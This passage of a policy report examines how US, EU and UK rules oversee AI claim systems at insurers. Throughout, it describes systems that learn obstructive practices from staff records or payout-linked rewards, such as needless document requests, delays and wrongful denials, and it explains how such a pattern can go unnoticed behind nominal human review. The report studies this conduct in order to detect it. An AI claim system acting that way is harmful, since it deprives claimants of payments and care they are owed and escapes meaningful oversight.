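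Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to NAIC minutes and slides, some states added the questions to an examination they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire, and each state could change them. State officials met almost weekly to share their experiences, and the working group surveyed the companies. The pilot was to run through September, though not every state expected to finish by then.

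Although the exercise was a pilot, Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive An NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advised insurers that received a request to treat it as an early examination inquiry, since a state could make participation compulsory and the answers might influence later examinations.

The Supplement has four parts, called exhibits. This is how they stood in version 5.0, which the working group published for comment on August 31:

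| Exhibit | What it asks for | Use in finding a learned obstructive pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number and type of AI systems in each area of work, and a list of models with their uses and risks | Shows where to look |
| B | The insurer's program for governing AI, including testing, vendors, human review, complaints and any staff cuts that came with a system | Shows whether anyone would be in a position to notice |
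| C | Details of high-risk models, including limits, test results, monitoring and checks against unfair-claims law | Could reveal the pattern if the tests measure it |
| D | The data used in models and where they came from | Could reveal the source, if an examiner asks about staff decisions |

Examiners start with Exhibit A, which could miss some relevant software. It counts models with a direct consumer impact, which either automate a decision or suggest an answer to the person who decides. It doesn't count models that only supply information, which the Supplement calls "support". A program that summarises claim files for adjusters could qualify as support even if its summaries routinely leave out the plumber's report. Software that drafts document requests could also be missed, because an insurer might class it as administrative. An examiner interested in obstruction should ask specifically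 about both kinds of software.

Exhibit D has a similar gap. It lists 24 types of data, from aerial imagery to weather, and has a final row where the regulator can specify others. The list includes loss experience, but not adjusters' past decisions, their letters and notes, or reviewers' overrides, which are the records a system would learn harmful practices from. An examiner can add these records in the final row, and the insurer is then asked how the model uses them, including in training. If nobody adds them, an insurer can answer every question in Exhibit D truthfully without mentioning that the system learned from its staff.

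A more promising question in Exhibit B covers how the insurer finds errors in systems that affect consumers, whether those systems handle a high volume of transactions, and whether the insurer cut staff when it introduced them. Together, the answers would show an examiner whether 8,000 denials a year now go to three reviewers or to ten.

### Objections and version 7.0

Insurers' trade associations objected before the pilot began. Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reports complaints in December 2025 that the pilot was one-sided and compulsory for companies, had no defined length and might lead to penalties. According to Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States*, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association raised a narrower problem, that answering the questions could breach confidentiality terms in some members' contracts with AI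 vendors. This is a real difficulty for insurers that have already signed such contracts, but it is also a reason to include an exception for regulators in any new ones.

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) wanted the inquiry to leave out algorithms that don't make decisions by themselves. The regulators refused because such systems still influence the people who decide, according to minutes published by the NAIC (2026). Under the ACLI's proposal, an insurer could have excluded a system from the inquiry just by having a person click "approve" on its decisions.

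More than 20 comment letters followed on version 6.0, and the working group responded with version 7.0 in November. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the changes. The most useful addition concerns the human in the loop. It directs regulators to consider:

- whether reviewers have genuine power to overturn a decision, change it or refer it upward, and whether the insurer's records show them overriding the system;
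- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the tool performs;
- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show that it works through measures such as override and escalation rates.

The escalation rate is the share of cases that reviewers pass to someone more senior. Both this rate and the override rate can reveal a review that is only a formality. If reviewers see 8,000 recommended denials in a year and override and escalate none, either the system is nearly perfect or the reviewers are doing little checking. A healthy override rate is weaker evidence than a rate near zero, because most of the overrides may cut payments. An examiner should therefore ask whether each override raised or cut the payment. Neither rate captures harmful practices that reviewers accept because they share them. Results from seeded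 test claims would be better evidence of what reviewers can catch, and an insurer that has them could give them to the examiner.

Version 7.0 also includes questions about whether a model's validators are independent of its developers, which changes lead the insurer to retest it, and how the insurer learns about problems in a vendor's system. It pairs questions with requests for documents, so examiners don't have to rely on a manager's description. The working group left the standards for judging that evidence to its existing handbooks and rejected the formal evidence frameworks that several commenters had proposed.

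Other changes favored the industry. The working group dropped a separate question about agentic AI and another about testing for proxies, which are facts such as a postcode that can stand in for race. It limited Exhibit D to high-risk models. It also removed the request for a detailed list of experts from the checklist version of Exhibit B, but kept it in the narrative version.

Regulators may now exclude generalized linear models, rule-based systems, deterministic algorithms and fixed formulas from the Supplement, on the reasoning that insurers' rate filings already give regulators enough information about them. This concession could matter a good deal for claims, because rate filings cover how an insurer sets prices, not how it handles claims. Cigna's PxDx, which matched diagnoses with a list of procedures, looks like a rule-based system, and so does a program like Colossus, with its thousands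 of rules. The exclusion remains at the regulator's discretion, despite industry requests to make it firmer, and a regulator examining claims has good reason not to grant it.

Insurers also argued unsuccessfully for a narrower definition of harm to consumers. Version 5.0 defined an adverse consumer outcome as one that violates regulatory standards. Version 7.0 uses the term "Adverse Consumer Impact", which doesn't require a violation, and insurers worry that it could cover lawful acts such as a premium increase. The broader definition is better for finding obstruction, because nobody can tell whether a second document request was lawful without examining why the system sent it.

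The working group had planned to put version 7.0 forward for adoption at the NAIC's meeting, held in Dallas from November 14 to 17 according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). Legal 500's account, dated November 18, still describes adoption as a plan, so an insurer should confirm the result with its regulator before treating version 7.0 as final. Even if adopted, the Supplement would be optional for each state and would add no legal duty to monitor outcomes.

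### What AM Best would accept as evidence

In his August presentation to the working group, Imsirovic went beyond the questionnaire by describing what good answers would look like. He stressed that he was not announcing any change to AM Best's rating criteria.

He named five things that should lead an insurer to strengthen its controls: the importance of the decision, how much the system can do alone, how hard its results are to explain, how quickly it can change, and how much the insurer depends on someone else for it. A claim system that drafts payment letters with a vendor's model might do little alone but leave the insurer heavily dependent on the vendor.

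According to the NAIC minutes, Imsirovic also thought that monitoring should lead to action. When a model drifts, he would look for a changed threshold, a restriction on its use or extra human review. He called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. To check for obstruction, an examiner can ask for the last three alarms about document requests or delays and what the insurer did about each. A company that can't name one may have had no problems, or may have set its alarms so that they never go off.

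He also described "fragile tool layering", which happens when a company adds a tool to an existing process without changing the work or who is responsible for it. The company drifts into this arrangement when a pilot goes well and more people start using the tool without anyone updating the process. In a claims department, for example, the reviewers' quota might have been set when they still wrote the letters themselves.

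Some of his evidence came from outside insurance. The UK's AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England, had reviewed more than 177,000 tools that developers built for AI agents over 16 months. Tools that change something in an outside system rose from about a quarter of usage to 65%. The number of servers that could execute payments grew from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures describe what developers are building and don't measure what insurers have deployed.

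In other tests, the institute gave AI models ten times the computing budget for simulated cyberattacks, and their performance improved by 59% without retraining. Imsirovic concluded that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. This distinction matters when an insurer answers version 7.0's question about which changes lead to new tests. If the insurer lists only new versions of the model, a revised playbook can introduce a harmful practice without triggering a test.

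Finally, many insurers may depend on the same vendor, so one weakness can affect them all. Comparing a system with other companies' results may not reveal the problem, because ten insurers with the same software may show the same rate of needless requests. Each insurer sees only its own dependency, so an examiner who sees answers from all ten is better placed to notice that they share a vendor.

### State laws on who may deny care

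Health insurance has the most explicit rules about human decisions. Mondaq's October article must be leaving out laws on utilization review when it calls Colorado the only state that has imposed new requirements through legislation. Five of the utilization review laws show how much the details vary.

| State and law | Trigger | Reviewer | Independence of judgment | Disclosure | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
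| California, SB 1120 (in force 2025) | Denial, delay or modification of care on grounds of medical necessity | Licensed physician, or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Written policies describe the tool's use and oversight | Tool open to inspection; insurer reviews outcomes periodically |
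| Arizona, HB 2175 (in force July 2026) | Denial of a claim or prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity | Medical director, individually | Must use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on any other source's recommendation | No duty specific to AI | No duty specific to AI |
| Maryland, HB 820 (in force October 2025) | Denial, delay or modification of care | Clinician, under the state's review law | Tool may not replace the clinician's role | Written policies, and reports to the regulator on AI use in adverse decisions | Tool open to inspection; insurer reviews outcomes at least quarterly |
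| Nebraska, LB 77 (in force 2026) | Denial, delay or modification of care on grounds of medical necessity | Clinician | Algorithm may not be the sole basis | Insurer tells patients, doctors and the public that it uses AI | Subject to the regulator's examination |
| Texas, SB 815 (in force September 2025) | Adverse determination about medical necessity | Clinician, under the state's review law | Automated system may not make the determination even in part | Denial notice describes the screening criteria | Regulator may inspect the system at any time |

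Indiana, Iowa, Georgia, Utah and Washington also have laws in this field, and an insurer there can sort its duties under the same headings.

"Modification" can include approving ten days of rehabilitation when the doctor asked for twenty. This is the closest equivalent in health care to a reduced payment, and Arizona's law, which is written in terms of denials, may not cover it. "Delay" is harder to apply. California's law plainly covers software that holds back a decision on whether treatment is necessary. But if the software asks for another copy of a scan because the file looks incomplete, the insurer could argue that it hasn't yet considered medical necessity, even though a patient waiting for surgery would notice little difference.

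Arizona has the clearest rule on independence, requiring a medical director to use independent judgment on each denial. A director who signs a batch of denials without opening the files would have trouble claiming to have done so. But the rule applies to one decision at a time, and a director who reads every file may still share the insurer's habits. Texas has the strictest wording, since it forbids an automated system to make an adverse determination even partly. The reach of that ban depends on what counts as "making" a determination. Software that only puts the weakest requests at the top of a doctor's pile can influence all of the doctor's decisions, but it arguably doesn't make any of them.

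Of these five states, only California and Maryland require insurers to review the tool's outcomes regularly. This duty is the most likely to expose an obstructive pattern the tool has learned, and Maryland's quarterly reviews would limit how long one could go unnoticed. But neither state requires insurers to have independent people re-decide denials that weren't appealed. An insurer could find every quarter that the system denies care at the same rate as staff used to, and conclude that it works without checking whether the denials were correct.

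California and Maryland also prohibit the tool from basing its determination solely on a group data set. A system trained on past patients necessarily uses group data, so in practice the rule requires the system to consider the individual patient as well. The rule doesn't require anyone to ask whether the insurer treated those past patients properly.

None of the five laws would help the homeowner with the burst pipe. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a group of state lawmakers who write model laws, proposed one that could have helped. The proposal drew on a bill that failed in Florida. According to NAIC minutes (2025), it would require an insurer to record the basis for a denial, including what the AI system contributed. The denial notice would name a contact and state that AI was not the sole basis. The insurer's claims manual would have to explain how the insurer uses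 AI.

Four trade associations that represent most of the US industry, ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, and NAMIC (2025), argued in a letter to the legislators about the model act that AI benefits consumers as well as insurers by reducing costs and improving efficiency. According to the NAIC minutes, industry opposition was strong in September 2025. The model act would do little to reveal obstruction by delay even if states adopted it, because its duties begin only when a claim is denied. The required record of what the system contributed could still be valuable, because with enough of these records a supervisor could compare denials that cite the same reason and see whether they came from the same playbook.

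A Connecticut proposal from late 2026 would call for ongoing testing, which is closer to what a supervisor needs than another signature. The testing would expose an inherited practice only if the insurer tested against something other than its own past decisions. California's insurance department is collecting views through a survey and a public workshop on December 15, 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*. The department says the answers will inform future rules for AI in insurance, so it would be a good time to ask for separate figures on document requests and abandoned claims.

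### Medicare Advantage and WISeR

State laws on AI mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides state law for these plans except on licensing and solvency. Federal rules require these private plans to judge medical necessity from each patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan denies care as unnecessary, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the decision.

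In February 2024, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, explained how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but it may not rely on a larger data set in place of the patient's own circumstances, and a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care. This guidance addresses what the plaintiffs allege about UnitedHealth's nH Predict. CMS proposed further rules on AI later that year but left them out of its April 2025 final rule.

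The evidence on clinical sign-off is discouraging. The inspector general found that insurers reversed 95% of appealed nursing-facility denials for June 2024, about five months after the rule on individual circumstances took effect. The figure doesn't show that plans broke the rule, but insurers still issued many denials that they later reversed, despite the requirement that a clinician consider each patient.

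Another federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans, from 2026, to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorization for medical services. They must normally decide within seven days, or 72 hours in urgent cases. Each year they must also publish their approval and denial rates, the share of requests they approve after an appeal, and the average and median time to a decision.

These figures are useful for comparing plans, but they combine all medical services. Suppose a plan receives 100,000 requests and denies 7,700, including 200 of the 2,000 requests for nursing facilities. If it starts to deny 400 of the nursing-facility requests, the denial rate for those patients doubles from 10% to 20%, but the published rate rises only from 7.7% to 7.9%. The plan can see what happened in its own data, which the public doesn't have.

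Traditional Medicare has long required little prior authorization. A pilot that began in January 2026, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is testing wider use of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and certain nerve stimulators. If a company recommends against payment, a clinician must make the decision. A doctor can skip the advance request, but the claim then goes through review before Medicare pays it.

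The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, which CMS adjusts for their performance on quality measures. A system given this kind of target can learn to obstruct requests without learning it from staff. If a provider gives up after the first refusal, the company may be paid for savings that came from a patient going without necessary care. The requirement that a clinician make the decision limits this risk for individual requests, provided the clinician does not have the same incentive.

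Counting appeals would reveal little about WISeR, because a provider can't appeal a refusal before treatment, when no claim has yet been denied, but can resubmit the request as often as necessary. A supervisor should therefore count how many attempts each eventually approved request needed and how many refused requests were never resubmitted. If 100 requests are refused at first, 60 are approved on a second attempt and 40 are never resubmitted, there may be no appeals, but someone should still call the doctors of those 40 patients.

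### Attempts to override state laws

A national standard could replace several of these state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 against state AI laws that he considered onerous.

An executive order can direct federal agencies to sue or to withhold money, but it can't repeal a state statute. In June, *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warnings against it, while Congress had stalled.

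State insurance rules also have a protection that other AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not displace a state law regulating insurance unless it specifically concerns insurance. A federal AI law would therefore have to be drafted carefully to override the Model Bulletin or the unfair-claims acts. Congress could still pass such a law. In its March brief, the NAIC opposed any such override, arguing that it would discard the principles, guidance and examination tools that states had already built.

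In late 2026, a federal override looked unlikely to come soon. Mondaq's October article predicted no early progress on the competing bills in Congress. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the new majority as eager to investigate technology companies but without a settled plan for AI, and they think the states may move faster. An insurer that delays its monitoring in the hope of an override would take a considerable risk, especially since the unfair-claims laws predate AI and would probably survive.

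### Bad-faith lawsuits

A policyholder can usually sue an insurer for breach of contract. In many states the policyholder can also sue for bad faith, which may bring damages beyond the amount owed under the policy. Someone injured by a policyholder generally can't bring the same claim directly against the insurer, and the NAIC's model act on unfair claims practices doesn't create a private right to sue.

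To decide whether an insurer denied a claim in bad faith, courts commonly ask whether it had a reasonable basis for the denial and, if not, whether it knew that or recklessly ignored it. Many courts find no bad faith if the claim was "fairly debatable", meaning that reasonable people could disagree about whether the insurer owed the money.

A claim system can pass that test even when it handles claims badly. It can find a plausible reason for almost any denial, and a slightly dark photograph is enough to make a claim debatable. If the court asks only whether someone could reasonably have reached the result, it doesn't have to consider whether anyone examined the evidence or whether the system sends everyone the same letter.

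Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, has argued for procedural bad faith, under which an insurer's liability depends on how it handled a claim as well as what it decided. If an automated system handled the claim, the relevant facts would include whether a person with authority read the file, whether the insurer had tested the system, and what it did after a warning. An insurer that never checked the system could then be liable even if the denial was debatable.

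In *Zilisch v. State Farm* (2000), the Arizona Supreme Court held that an insurer can be liable for bad faith even when a claim is fairly debatable, if it doesn't investigate, evaluate and process the claim reasonably. The jury had heard evidence that State Farm set arbitrary goals for reducing payments, and that adjusters' salaries and bonuses depended partly on how much they paid out. The court treated this evidence as relevant to bad faith. Similar evidence about an automated claim system's training targets could also be relevant.

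Under this approach, insurers could face lawsuits over procedural faults that made no difference to the payment, and they might respond by producing more paperwork instead of making better decisions. Juries would also have to judge whether a company's testing was adequate, which experts disagree about. Requiring the policyholder to show that the fault caused a loss or a delay would remove many trivial cases, but it would also exclude some people who can't prove what a fair process would have found.

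Existing law already holds insurers responsible for their claims decisions, whatever tools they use. Insurers make this point themselves, and the NAIC agrees. But that responsibility doesn't give policyholders evidence of a harmful practice. A homeowner who receives a polite second request for photographs has no reason to suspect that an automated system is behind it, and few lawyers would take a case about one letter.

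Plaintiffs in a lawsuit can obtain records that no examiner has requested, as when the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce pay and disciplinary records. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), however, the US Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish an insurer for conduct unlike what harmed the plaintiff. A homeowner's lawyer would therefore need records of needless photograph requests to other policyholders. Evidence of harsh treatment in injury claims, for example, would be much less useful.

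This gives an insurer's lawyers an uncomfortable choice, because supervisors who look for obstructive practices create documents that a plaintiff may later obtain, but if nobody looks, the practices continue and the number of possible plaintiffs grows. An insurer that found the photograph requests, stopped them and paid the 50 people who had given up would have a damaging report in its files, but also a record of having acted on it.

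## Meeting European, British and international rules

Most US rules that require a person to approve a decision concern denials of medical care. European data protection law gives similar protection to almost anyone about whom a computer makes an important decision, including a homeowner claiming for a burst pipe. The EU's AI Act has few rules that apply to insurance claims. Insurance supervisors expect insurers to monitor their systems, but not all of these expectations are binding.

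### Claims handling under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count. For insurance, the list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, describes the category in the same terms. Claims handling and the detection of fraudulent claims are not on the list. Software that rejects a customer's claim for physiotherapy is therefore not normally high-risk, even though the private health insurer's pricing model is.

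A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Suppose a health insurer builds a model that predicts each customer's treatment costs. The model is not high-risk if the insurer uses the predictions only to choose which claims to check, but it becomes high-risk if the insurer also uses them to set premiums at renewal. Another entry in Annex III covers systems used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, including healthcare. A statutory health fund's claim system could therefore be high-risk when a private insurer's is not.

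The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, and some people in the industry see reasons to consider claims handling. Europe's actuarial association, AAE (2025), told EIOPA that automated claims handling in property and casualty insurance may pose significant risks. For now, the Act requires little for an ordinary claim system beyond telling customers when they are dealing with AI.

Even for the listed uses, the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

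### Articles 14 and 26

An insurer can still use the high-risk rules as a model for its claim system. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act appears to be the first EU law to name one. They criticise the Act for giving the provider the duty to enable awareness of the bias, when the bias occurs among the staff of the deployer, the company that uses the system, and motivation and working conditions can contribute to it. For example, a provider could put a warning on the reviewer's screen, but the insurer could still give that reviewer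 two minutes for each claim. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on the bias.

Article 26 fills part of this gap. It requires the deployer to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Insurers that comply with the governance rules in EU financial law are treated as meeting the monitoring duty.

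EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) reports that European insurers mostly develop their AI systems in-house. An insurer that did so for a high-risk use would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after launch to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, a common problem in claims. This can happen when reviewers accept a system's requests for photographs and developers feed those requests back into training. Article 72 adds a duty to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Both duties concern the system's behaviour over many cases, but a supervisor of an ordinary claim system would have to adopt them voluntarily.

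### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to all claims made by individuals rather than companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An insurer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the claimant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which injury and medical claims nearly always contain.

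Germany has used the room left for national law to let insurers decide claims automatically if they grant what the claimant asked for. Insurers may also do so when they apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if they don't pay in full, the claimant can ask for a person to intervene.

A refusal to pay for a ruined kitchen very probably has a legal effect, because it denies a sum the homeowner claims under a contract. A low settlement may too. A second request for photographs is harder to bring under Article 22. An insurer would argue that it hasn't decided anything yet and that a week's wait is not significant. That argument is weaker if the software closes the file after 30 days without a reply, because closing the file ends the claim.

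### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The EU's Court of Justice gave "decision" a broad meaning in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score while the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

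The court worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation of the score, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. A claimant could face the same gap when a vendor scores claims and the insurer follows the scores. The vendor may then have duties under Article 22, unless it processes the data only on the insurer's behalf, in which case the duties stay with the insurer.

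In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

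In the burst pipe claim, an insurer might explain that the system would have recommended payment if it had classed the leak as sudden. The homeowner could then point to the plumber's report, which would help correct that decision. A consumer group that collected 50 such explanations might also notice the same reason in all of them. But claimants have to ask for an explanation, and people who have given up on a claim seldom do.

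### When a human approval is only nominal

Adding a human reviewer takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer plays a real part in it. Under guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token approval doesn't count. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts and found the human involvement little more than symbolic.

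Suppose Example Mutual opens a branch in an EU country. Its system classes a burst pipe as a slow leak and recommends denying a €6,000 claim. The reviewer sees a summary and a button marked "confirm". He has to review 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which is two minutes each, and he needs a manager's permission to reverse one. He confirms the denial without opening the plumber's report. In a month he reviews 4,800 recommendations and reverses five.

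The insurer would struggle to show that the reviewer decided the claim. He had too little time to examine the evidence and limited power to act on it, and nearly all of the system's recommendations became the final decisions, as with SCHUFA's scores. The denial therefore probably counts as solely automated, even though his name is in the database.

His colleague has 20 minutes for each claim and can order payment herself. She opens the plumber's report, reads about both the sudden failure and the old corrosion, and denies the claim because she thinks the corrosion was the cause. This decision falls outside Article 22 because she took a meaningful part in it, even though she agreed with the system and may be wrong. She may also share the habits that the system learned from staff.

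The first reviewer's low reversal rate doesn't settle the matter by itself, and results from seeded test claims would be stronger evidence.

Article 22 does not itself require the insurer to count errors across claims, but the recitals call for suitable statistical procedures and for measures to correct inaccuracies. The recitals explain the law but are not binding on their own. The GDPR also requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it starts extensive automated evaluation that significantly affects people, and to review that assessment when the risk changes. An insurer could use the assessment to plan its monitoring, but it could also write one about data security that never mentions document requests.

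In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that an insurer could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

### EIOPA's opinion

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) covers insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which include most claim systems. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors and based it on existing insurance law, so it creates no new duties. When the draft came out, the insurers' association, Insurance Europe (2025), warned that supervisors might still treat the Opinion's expectations as binding.

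EIOPA asks insurers to assess each system's risk, considering how many customers it affects, how independently it acts and how much harm it could do, and then to match the controls to that risk. Its opinion also notes that insurance law requires suitable controls on mathematical models whether or not they count as AI, so relabelling a claim system as a set of rules wouldn't free it from supervision. One version of the American questionnaire, by contrast, lets regulators leave out rule-based software.

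The opinion's expectations on data are the most relevant to habits learned from staff. Training and test data should be complete, accurate and appropriate, and insurers should document and address the data's limitations. An annex of optional examples includes recording how developers selected and labelled the "ground truth", the data they treat as correct. In a footnote, EIOPA defines ground truth as "real world data used to train and test the AI system". By that definition, an adjuster's wrongful denial is ground truth if it was used in training, because it really happened. The international supervisors' association reproduces the example but defines ground truth more strictly, as information known to be true from direct observation. Insurers should use the stricter definition, which past denials don't meet until someone has checked them.

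For high-impact systems, the annex also suggests keeping the code, training data, settings and random seeds. Developers would need these records to retrain the system without one office's files. If keeping everything is too burdensome, the insurer may use other measures that keep the model auditable.

The opinion gives the board overall responsibility and assigns checks to compliance, audit, data protection and actuarial staff. None of them has a specific duty to check whether claimants receive what they are owed, so an insurer should give someone that duty. The opinion also mentions a dialogue with "social partners", usually meaning unions and employers, about the effects of AI at work. Adjusters could use it to describe habits recorded in the training files. A less helpful passage allows human oversight to compensate for a system that nobody can fully explain, but this works only if reviewers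 can reach the underlying evidence.

EIOPA expects insurers to monitor the outcomes of their AI systems regularly across claims, and to audit the systems where appropriate. But the metrics it suggests mostly compare groups of people. If a system sends the needless photograph request to 500 of 5,000 women with water claims and 500 of 5,000 men, the rate is 10% for both. The system therefore passes a test of demographic parity, which requires equal rates of a favourable outcome. It may also pass a test of individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment, if all claimants with the same kind of loss get the same needless request. These tests can detect discrimination, but an insurer also needs to measure whether the requests ever change a payment.

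The opinion's legal basis is also somewhat uncertain for claims. Its main fairness provision comes from the Insurance Distribution Directive, an EU law on selling and servicing policies whose definition of distribution excludes professional claims management. An insurer could therefore argue that the provision doesn't apply to its claims department. That argument would not work against the governance rules in Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' finances and management, because those rules cover the whole business.

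In February 2026 EIOPA published a survey showing that about two thirds of European insurers were using or piloting generative AI, mostly at an early stage. EIOPA plans more detailed guidance on particular uses, and in August 2027 it is due to examine how national supervisors have applied the opinion.

### The UK's claims rules and Consumer Duty

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its ordinary rules to claims, whatever software the insurer uses. An insurer must handle claims promptly and fairly, give policyholders reasonable guidance, and keep them informed of progress. It must not reject a claim unreasonably, and it must pay promptly once the two sides agree a settlement. Policyholders can also claim damages in court if an insurer fails to pay within a reasonable time.

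The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Firms may not put unreasonable barriers in the way of customers who want to use a product, which for insurance includes making a claim. The FCA calls such needless friction "sludge". Repeat requests for photographs fit that description well if they never change the payment.

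Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers receive, check whether some groups fare worse than others, and report to their board at least once a year. If monitoring shows that they have caused foreseeable harm, firms must take appropriate action, which may include compensation. Under separate complaints rules, they must look for and correct recurring problems behind individual complaints. Firms can't meet these duties by having a reviewer approve each denial, because the duties require them to look across claims.

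Detection still depends largely on what the firm measures. In a 2024 review of outcome monitoring at insurers, the FCA found that many tracked whether staff had completed a process instead of what happened to customers. If an insurer reported only that it sent every document request within two days, its board would see a score of 100% for a practice that drove 50 people to abandon valid claims. If it also reported how many claimants never replied, and what a sample of them said on the phone, the board could notice the harm. The duty to compare groups, like EIOPA's metrics, may not reveal a practice that harms all groups equally.

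The Duty generally protects a firm's own customers, so it usually doesn't cover a cyclist injured by an insured driver, although low offers are a particular risk in injury claims. Other FCA rules give motor insurers three months to make such claimants a reasoned offer or explain why they won't. EU law contains a similar rule. The deadline helps prevent insurers from ignoring claims but does little to ensure that their offers are high enough.

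### British law on automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. An insurer no longer needs a contract, consent or legal authorisation to automate a significant decision if the decision doesn't use sensitive data such as health records. It still needs a lawful basis for processing the data, and it must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

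This makes a burst pipe claim easier to automate fully than a broken leg claim. Decisions based even partly on health data still face restrictions close to the old ones, so an injury claim will usually need either explicit consent or meaningful human involvement. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and firms must consider how far profiling produced the result. The reviewer with two minutes for each claim would probably not count as meaningfully involved under this test either.

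The new law may make insurers more honest about how they decide home claims, since an insurer that can lawfully automate these decisions has less reason to hire someone to click "confirm". But claimants have to ask for a person to review a decision. If few do, just as few appeal, the insurer will depend on its Consumer Duty monitoring to find the other wrongful denials.

### The international supervisors' paper

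The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) explains how existing IAIS principles apply to AI and sets no new requirements. One principle is that insurers should handle claims in a timely, fair and transparent manner.

The paper points out that people can't easily oversee a purchased system when they have little access to its code or training data. It suggests automatic checks on inputs and outputs, and a switch that stops the system under set conditions. The people responsible for oversight should be independent of those who built the model, and the company culture should let staff raise problems. For systems that learn by trial and error, senior managers should be open about the objectives and how the system balances short-term and long-term rewards,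 which would make a claim system rewarded for low payouts difficult to defend.

The IAIS also argues that supervisors have traditionally focused on checks before a system goes live, and that AI may require more attention to outcomes. It suggests using dashboards to track results for different customer groups over time. When claimants dispute a decision, it wants them to be able to correct the data the system used, get a meaningful explanation and reach a person.

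One of its sample explanations may leave a claimant with little useful information. The insurer tells the claimant that the claim's timing and nature "matched patterns requiring additional verification". That could be true even if the system had learned to send needless requests on water claims. The claimant learns that someone asked for more proof on similar claims, but not whether anyone needed it. A better explanation would name the fact in doubt and state how the requested document could change the payment.

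### A person for each decision, or a search for harm

The table compares the rules as they apply to a homeowner's burst pipe claim.

| Rule | Applies to the claim | Must a person be involved? | Must the insurer look for harm across claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's high-risk duties | No | No duty for this claim | No duty for this claim |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision has a significant effect | Before a denial, or on request if an exception applies | No explicit duty |
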